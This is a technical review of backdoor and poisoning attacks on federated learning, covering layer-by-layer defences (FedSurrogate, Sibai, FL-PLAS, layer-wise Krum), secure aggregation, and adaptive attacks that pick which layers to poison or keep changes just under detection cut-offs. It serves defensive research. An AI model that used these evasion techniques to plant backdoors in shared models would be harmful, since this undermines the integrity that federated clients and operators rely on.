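On CIFAR-10, the layer-wise attack was the hardest to separate from honest updates, and the server wrongly flagged 16.4 percent of honest clients. The abstract's claim that this rate stays below 10 percent for all attack types therefore holds only for the three main attacks. The paper gives no results for plain averaging or other defences against these evasive attacks, so we can't tell how much of the attacks' low success rate is due to FedSurrogate.

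The share of clients that are malicious matters more than the total number of clients. With 20 percent of clients malicious, the success rate of the centralised attack stayed below 2.5 percent as the federation grew from 20 to 100 clients. With 20 clients, the success rate was below 1.6 percent when up to 35 percent of them were malicious, but it rose to 15 percent when 40 percent were malicious and to 75 percent when 45 percent were.

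### Training a detector

The defences so far use hand-written rules, but *Sibai* (Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2025) trains a neural network to recognise poisoned models. The server cuts each model into slices, compresses each slice and measures its distance and angle from the same slice of the global model (*Supplementary Material for Sibai*). The compression keeps a fixed number of values per slice, so small slices lose nothing. This should help preserve changes in a small final layer if it has its own slice.

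The detector is a Siamese network, in which two identical copies of a network each convert one model into a list of 512 numbers. Training moves the lists for poisoned models away from the global model's list and those for honest models towards it. A second, small network then converts the distance between two lists into a probability that one of the models is malicious.

Götz and colleagues trained the detector on examples from simulated federations with 11 honest and nine malicious clients. The attacks were four kinds of backdoor and one untargeted attack that assigns random labels. They tested the detector in new federations, but with the same five kinds of attack. In ten tests on moderately uneven data, it never flagged an honest client and missed only one malicious client, whose backdoor had no effect on the global model.

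They also tested attackers who penalised unusual distances or angles during training. The detector missed up to three malicious clients in a test, but their backdoors stayed weak, although accuracy fell by 9 percentage points in the worst case. Training the detector took almost 24 hours, while checking 20 models took about five seconds, similar to Krum.

A direct edit to the final layer would be a new kind of attack for this detector. The slices might reveal the edit, but the detector was trained to recognize the effects of training on poisoned data, and the edit might not resemble those effects.

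### Keeping the final layer out of the average

*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) prevents final-layer-only attacks without detecting them. Each client keeps its own classifier and sends only its feature extractor to the server. The server averages the extractors and sends the result back, and each client combines it with its own classifier. A malicious change to the final layer therefore never reaches other clients, however many clients are malicious.

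The drawback is that the clients no longer share a complete model. Each final layer learns from only one client's data, and a new client has to train its own. The server also doesn't check the extractors, so a single client could still sabotage the shared part.

Zhang and colleagues based the design on an experiment with LeNet, a small digit recogniser. They trained a clean model and a backdoored one, then exchanged their classifiers. The backdoor success rate was 100 percent with the poisoned classifier and 10 percent with the clean one, whichever extractor they used. (With ten classes, 10 percent means that the backdoor had no effect.)

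This seems to contradict Zhuang and colleagues, who found that a small network's output layer couldn't carry the backdoor alone. But the LeNet classifier had two layers, so it probably included the layer that mattered in the other network. Zhang and colleagues also report the same pattern in ResNet-18. This is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding that ResNet-18's final layer was critical only together with convolutional layers. The triggers and training differed, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

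In the federated tests, 30 of 100 clients took part in each round, and the data were very uneven (α = 0.2). Even with 90 percent of clients malicious, an ordinary trigger succeeded among honest clients 10 percent of the time on MNIST, 5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was one to three percentage points lower than with plain averaging and no attack. An edge-case backdoor still succeeded 47 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent under plain averaging.

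The result also depended on which layers the clients kept. In MobileNet, a compact image-recognition model, the backdoor success rate was 11 percent when the cut was at layer 10 or 11, 37 percent at layer 12 and zero at the classifier. The jump at layer 12 has no obvious explanation, which suggests the best cut has to be found by testing.

An attacker who poisons the extractor could bypass this protection, since Zhuang and colleagues installed a backdoor in a small network without changing its output layer. Zhang and colleagues mentioned that attack but tested only data poisoning.

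### Which attacks did the tests include?

Only FedSurrogate's tests included attacks on chosen layers. The others used attacks that change the whole model, or at least don't select layers.

| Defence | Data | Malicious clients (%) | Attacks | Attacks on chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | Reddit posts, MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 10–40 per round | Six backdoors, label flipping | No |
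| FedRoLa | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Shakespeare text, phone sensors | 25 | Six untargeted | No |
| LASA | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, FEMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Shakespeare text | 5–30 | Eight untargeted | No |
| LEGATO | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 16 or 44 | Two untargeted | No |
| FedSurrogate | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 10–45 | Three ordinary backdoors, three evasive ones | Yes, two |
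| Sibai | CIFAR-10 | 45 | Four backdoors, random labels | No |
| FL-PLAS | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Up to 90 | Three backdoors | No |

None of these papers compares a whole-update check with a layer-by-layer one against an attack on the final layer alone. The layer-wise attack on FedSurrogate probably poisoned the final layer of ResNet-18 along with other layers, since Zhuang and colleagues found that layer critical for simple triggers. Zhang and colleagues exchanged classifiers but did not send the resulting models to a server that checks updates.

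Two papers compare the same defence with and without checking layers separately, though only against ordinary attacks. Lin and colleagues ran FLD on CIFAR-10 with one outlier score for the whole model. As the attackers poisoned more of their data, the backdoor success rate first rose and then fell, because heavier poisoning made the backdoor stronger but also easier to detect. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence for scoring layers separately.

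FedRoLa has two versions, which use different similarity scores. Yan and colleagues tested it with the whole model treated as one layer. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell as a result, averaged over five untargeted attacks.

| Dataset | Loss with the more expensive score | Loss with the cheaper score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 0.6 |
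| Shakespeare text | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Phone sensors | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Scoring each layer separately improved the less compute-intensive score on every dataset but made little difference to the more compute-intensive one, except on the phone data. These attacks spread their changes over the whole model, so a score for the whole update loses little of the signal. An attack on the final layer alone would be a much harder test of the advantage of separate scores.

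## When do layer-by-layer checks fail?

Zhuang and colleagues ran the most direct test of a layer-by-layer check, using their own layer-wise poisoning attack. MultiKrum had rejected this attack more often than FLAME had, so they adapted MultiKrum to work on single layers. For each layer, the server computes Krum scores from that layer's parameters alone, then averages the layer over the clients with the lowest scores. The server can therefore reject one layer from a client and still use the others.

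The attack survived. The table compares this version with ordinary MultiKrum on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Network and client data | Backdoor success, whole update | Backdoor success, layer by layer | Accuracy, whole update | Accuracy, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, IID | 95.2 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| VGG19, IID | 94.4 | 94.8 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-18, non-IID | 90.1 | 52.4 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
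| VGG19, non-IID | 75.9 | 64.3 | 69.3 | 69.8 |

The layer-wise version helped most on non-IID data, which is surprising because outliers are usually harder to find there. This is possibly because a backdoor spread over several layers works only if enough of them pass the checks in the same round. If it needs four layers and each passes half the time, independently, all four pass in only about 6 percent of rounds.

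The two versions may also keep different numbers of clients. The ordinary version kept four of ten, while the formula for the layer-wise version gives eight with the same settings. Keeping eight makes it easier for a malicious layer to get in but halves its weight in the average, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of scoring each layer separately.

### The final layer stood out, but the convolutional layers didn't

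To explain the result, Zhuang and colleagues plotted the Krum distances of the critical layers in ResNet-18 on IID data. The poisoned final layer was easy to distinguish from benign ones, but the poisoned convolutional layers deviated only slightly, so they passed the check and carried the backdoor into the global model.

This result helps a server facing a final-layer-only attack, because the rest of the update is honest and discarding the final layer removes the backdoor. But the evidence is indirect, since the final layer in this test came from a model fully trained on the backdoor, and an attacker could send a smaller edit. The plot also covers only IID data. On non-IID data, honest clients often disagree most in the final layer.

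Discarding the final layer isn't enough to stop a partial-layer attack. The backdoor still worked on 87 percent of triggered images, so if the server did remove the poisoned final layer, the convolutional layers must have been able to trigger the backdoor through an honest final layer. The server would have done better to reject the whole client because its final layer was unusual. But an attacker who expected that could leave the final layer honest, and in an earlier test the attack remained effective without 60 percent of its critical layers.

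Checking each layer separately prevents other layers from masking a change, but a large layer's own parameters can still mask it. Under the noise model used earlier for distances, a change to ResNet-18's final layer must have a length of about 22σ to stand out by five standard deviations. For a convolutional layer with 2.4 million parameters, the length must be about 104σ.

### False alarms add up

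With 62 layers, an honest client has 62 chances of causing a false alarm. If each test wrongly flags 1 percent of honest layers and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.99⁶² ≈ 0.46

If layers were independent, a server that rejected every client with at least one flag would lose about four of nine honest clients per round. In practice, a client with unusual data tends to look unusual in several layers, so the loss would be smaller, but the server would have to measure how much smaller.

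The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each layer then gets a false-alarm rate of 0.016 percent, and the chance of flagging an honest client is at most 1 percent, whether or not the layers are independent. If the scores are normally distributed, the cut-off rises from 2.3 to 3.6 standard deviations. Because the squared distance grows with the square of the change's length, the higher cut-off lets the attacker make the change only about 24 percent longer.

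Setting the cut-off is harder. An honest layer's score should exceed it about once in 6,200 tests, and ten clients per round provide little data on such rare events, so the server has to assume a distribution for the scores. If honest clients produce extreme scores more often than a normal distribution predicts, false alarms become more common again.

Another option is to add up a client's scores over all the layers and test the total. This works well against changes spread over many layers but badly against a change in one. The following illustration assumes independent, normally distributed scores. It compares a client with one layer shifted by five standard deviations and a client with 17 layers shifted by 1.5 each. (Seventeen was the number of critical layers for image-specific triggers.)

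| Rule | Honest clients flagged (%) | One strongly shifted layer caught (%) | 17 slightly shifted layers caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent error rate in each layer | 46 | over 99 | 99 |
| Corrected cut-off in each layer | 1 | 92 | 27 |
| Total over all layers | 1 | 5 | 82 |

Adding the layers' scores together brings back the dilution that separate checks were meant to remove, although every layer now counts equally, whatever its size. A server could run both the corrected test and a test on the total score, allowing each a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

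False alarms do less damage if the server discards only the suspicious layer and keeps the client, as Xu and colleagues do in LASA. With a 1 percent error rate per layer, this loses 1 percent of honest layers instead of 46 percent of honest clients. Abacha and colleagues clear some suspects in a second stage and replace only selected layers of the others.

### Layers from different clients

Both of these remedies can combine layers from different sets of clients, and layers trained separately may not fit together. For example, a model might have two layers of one number each, and multiply its input by a and then by b. Both numbers start at 1, and the correct overall factor is 2. One client learns a = 2 and keeps b = 1, while another keeps a = 1 and learns b = 2, so both models are correct. If the server takes a from the first client and b from the second, the factor is 4. Averaging each layer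 gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is much closer to 2.

The risk is therefore greatest for rules that choose a single client for each layer, as a layer-wise version of Krum does. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) studies such rules. It uses a standard definition of robustness, under which a rule's expected output must stay within an angle α of the true gradient when f clients are malicious, with some limits on the output's size. The paper proves that a rule that meets this definition still meets it when the server applies the rule to each layer separately. The angle for the whole model is then the largest of the layers' angles.

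Applying Krum to each layer separately can't improve the original bound by Blanchard and colleagues for the worst layer, and may weaken it. The argument for a better guarantee is that Krum's angle grows with the number of parameters, and each layer has fewer of them. But splitting the model also shortens the gradient, and the sine of the angle is proportional to the noise divided by the length of the true gradient. Suppose two layers have equal noise, with a squared length of 1 each, and gradients with squared lengths of 4 and 1. The ratio of noise to gradient length is √(2/5) = 0.63 for the whole update, 0.5 for the first layer and 1 for the second. In general, the worst layer's ratio is never lower than that of the whole update.

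The theorem also doesn't address whether the chosen layers work well together after long local training, so we need measurements. García-Márquez and colleagues had each client train for ten epochs per round, with no attackers. They tested Krum, Bulyan and GeoMed, which selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others. The table gives average accuracy over the last ten rounds, in percent. EMNIST contains handwritten digits, and the CelebA task is to tell whether a celebrity is smiling. In the non-IID versions, each client holds the data of one writer or one celebrity.

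| Dataset | Krum, whole | Krum, by layer | GeoMed, whole | GeoMed, by layer | Bulyan, whole | Bulyan, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 87.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| EMNIST, IID | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| EMNIST, non-IID | 89.9 | 92.3 | 89.1 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| CelebA, IID | 91.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
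| CelebA, non-IID | 72.4 | 71.2 | 87.1 | 85.3 | 81.0 | 78.9 |

Mixing layers improved Krum and GeoMed on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, non-IID CelebA, Krum, GeoMed and Bulyan all lost one to two points. García-Márquez and colleagues attribute the gains to uneven layer sizes. In their small network, one layer has 1.6 million parameters and another about 600, so the distance between whole updates mostly reflects the larger layer. The gains may also come from using more clients' data, since ordinary Krum and GeoMed keep only one client's update per round. Bulyan, which already averages several clients' updates, gained almost nothing.

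The 16-percentage-point improvement that the paper highlights comes from a version of layer-by-layer checking that also shortens long updates and compares angles instead of distances. On non-IID CelebA, this version raised Krum's accuracy from 72.4 to 88.5 percent, but the same two changes without layer-by-layer checking already raised it to 87.0 percent. In the tests with attackers, malicious clients assigned random labels to some of their data. Accuracy stayed close to the level without an attack, but these tests provide little evidence about backdoors.

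### When the server can't see single updates

A layer-by-layer check needs every client's version of every layer, but secure aggregation hides these from the server. Clients add random masks to their updates, and the server can remove the masks only from the sum. In the usual sequence, which *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) describes, the server and clients set up shared secrets, the clients upload masked updates, and those who uploaded then reveal enough information for the server to unmask the sum.

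One compromise is to divide the clients into groups and use secure aggregation within each. The server sees only the group averages and applies a robust rule to them. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021), the server repeats this several times per round with new random groups. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) uses the same idea, called bucketing. Its clients have to clip and round their updates before masking them, because the masking works on a finite set of numbers.

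The server can still check each layer of a group average, but the signal is weaker. Averaging the updates of k clients divides the length of one attacker's change by k and its squared length by k², but it divides the typical variation in the squared distance only by k. A change that would stand out by five standard deviations in a single update therefore stands out by only one in a group of five. Rejecting a group also discards the updates of its honest members. With ten malicious clients among 100, about 42 percent of random groups of five contain at least one attacker.

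A second approach requires clients to prove that their updates are acceptable. In *zPROBE* (2022), the server sets a permitted range around the median of the group averages. Each client then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update lies in that range and reveals nothing else. A server could set a separate limit for each layer, but would still have to derive those limits from group averages.

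Secure multi-party computation is more flexible. Several parties hold pieces of the data and compute a result together, but no party sees the data itself. In *SLVR* (2025), they run a check on each client's model and obtain a hidden result of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. They multiply the update by this hidden number, add up the products and reveal only the sum. Because nobody learns who passed, the choice of check doesn't affect privacy, according to the paper. (*ByzSecAgg* (2023) also combines protection against malicious updates with privacy, and uses cryptographic commitments to ensure the integrity of the messages.)

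The parties could in principle compute one hidden result per layer instead. This would add little arithmetic for distances, because the squared distance between two whole updates is the sum of the squared distances between their layers. But it would require many more comparisons, and comparing hidden numbers usually takes much more computation than adding them. With ten clients and 62 layers, there would be 2,790 distances to compare rather than 45.

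The check also has to keep enough clients in every layer. If only one client passes in some layer, the published sum is that client's update for the layer, which is then no longer private. A layer-wise version of Krum would have this problem in every layer, because Krum is designed to select only one client.

The disguised scoring in FLD, the layer-counting defence, is simpler but provides less privacy than a protocol that reveals only the sum.

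### Attacks that adapt to the layers

Attackers have also begun to account for how updates differ between layers. The attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, by Yang, Yan and colleagues, keeps the size of the change in every layer close to what the server normally receives. They tested it against eight defences with one malicious client in ten, and on non-IID data the backdoor success rate averaged at least 92 percent under every defence.

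Matching the size of each layer's update mainly made the backdoor stronger, not better hidden. With VGG19 under FLAME, the server accepted 90 percent of malicious updates whether the attacker matched the size of the whole update or of each layer's. The backdoor success rate was 46 percent with whole-update matching and 97 percent with per-layer matching. DeepSight, one of the eight defences, inspects the final layer. It stopped the older layer-wise poisoning attack on CIFAR-100 but not the new one.

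*POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose which layers to poison, and was tested against six defences. Its largest gain over the attack by Zhuang and colleagues was for VGG19 on non-IID data under MultiKrum, where its backdoor success rate averaged 83 percent, compared with 41 percent for the earlier attack. For a small network protected by robust learning rate, *POLAR*'s success rate was only 12 percent.

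In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) confine untargeted attacks to a narrow path through the network, which they call a pill. On CIFAR-10, with IID data and a fifth of clients malicious, four existing attacks left the model with error rates of 46 to 58 percent under the MultiKrum defence, about the same as without an attack. With pills, the error rates rose to between 88 and 92 percent, about the same as random guessing. The method did not defeat every defence on every dataset. In the extended version (2024), FLTrust kept the error rate on handwritten digits to 11 percent or less.

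A pill touches every layer but changes few parameters in each, so a layer-by-layer check might find nothing unusual in any one layer, for the same reason that a whole-update check can miss a change in the final layer. Guo and colleagues used their knowledge of the attack to design a defence that combined angles with distances, but it did not stop the attack. They call for more fine-grained detection, and Foroughi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their Layer Smoothing attack.

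None of the established defences in these three papers scores every layer separately, so the attacks' success rates don't tell us how they would fare against a layer-by-layer check. (In the pill papers, "FLD" means FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, and not the layer-counting FLD.) The attack by Zhuang and colleagues was tested against two layer-by-layer checks. It beat layer-wise MultiKrum but failed against FedSurrogate. An attack that imitated the direction of honest layers also failed against FedSurrogate.

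Those tests still leave out attackers who design their attack around a particular defence. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes 13 such attacks, each adapted to one defence, and tests seven of them on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. One or two malicious clients out of 20 were enough to break most of the defences. The paper attributes this to defences that handle only large changes or only small ones, and to combined defences that merge methods of the same kind. Layer-by-layer outlier tests could have the same weakness, since an attacker who knows the cut-off for each layer can stay just below it.
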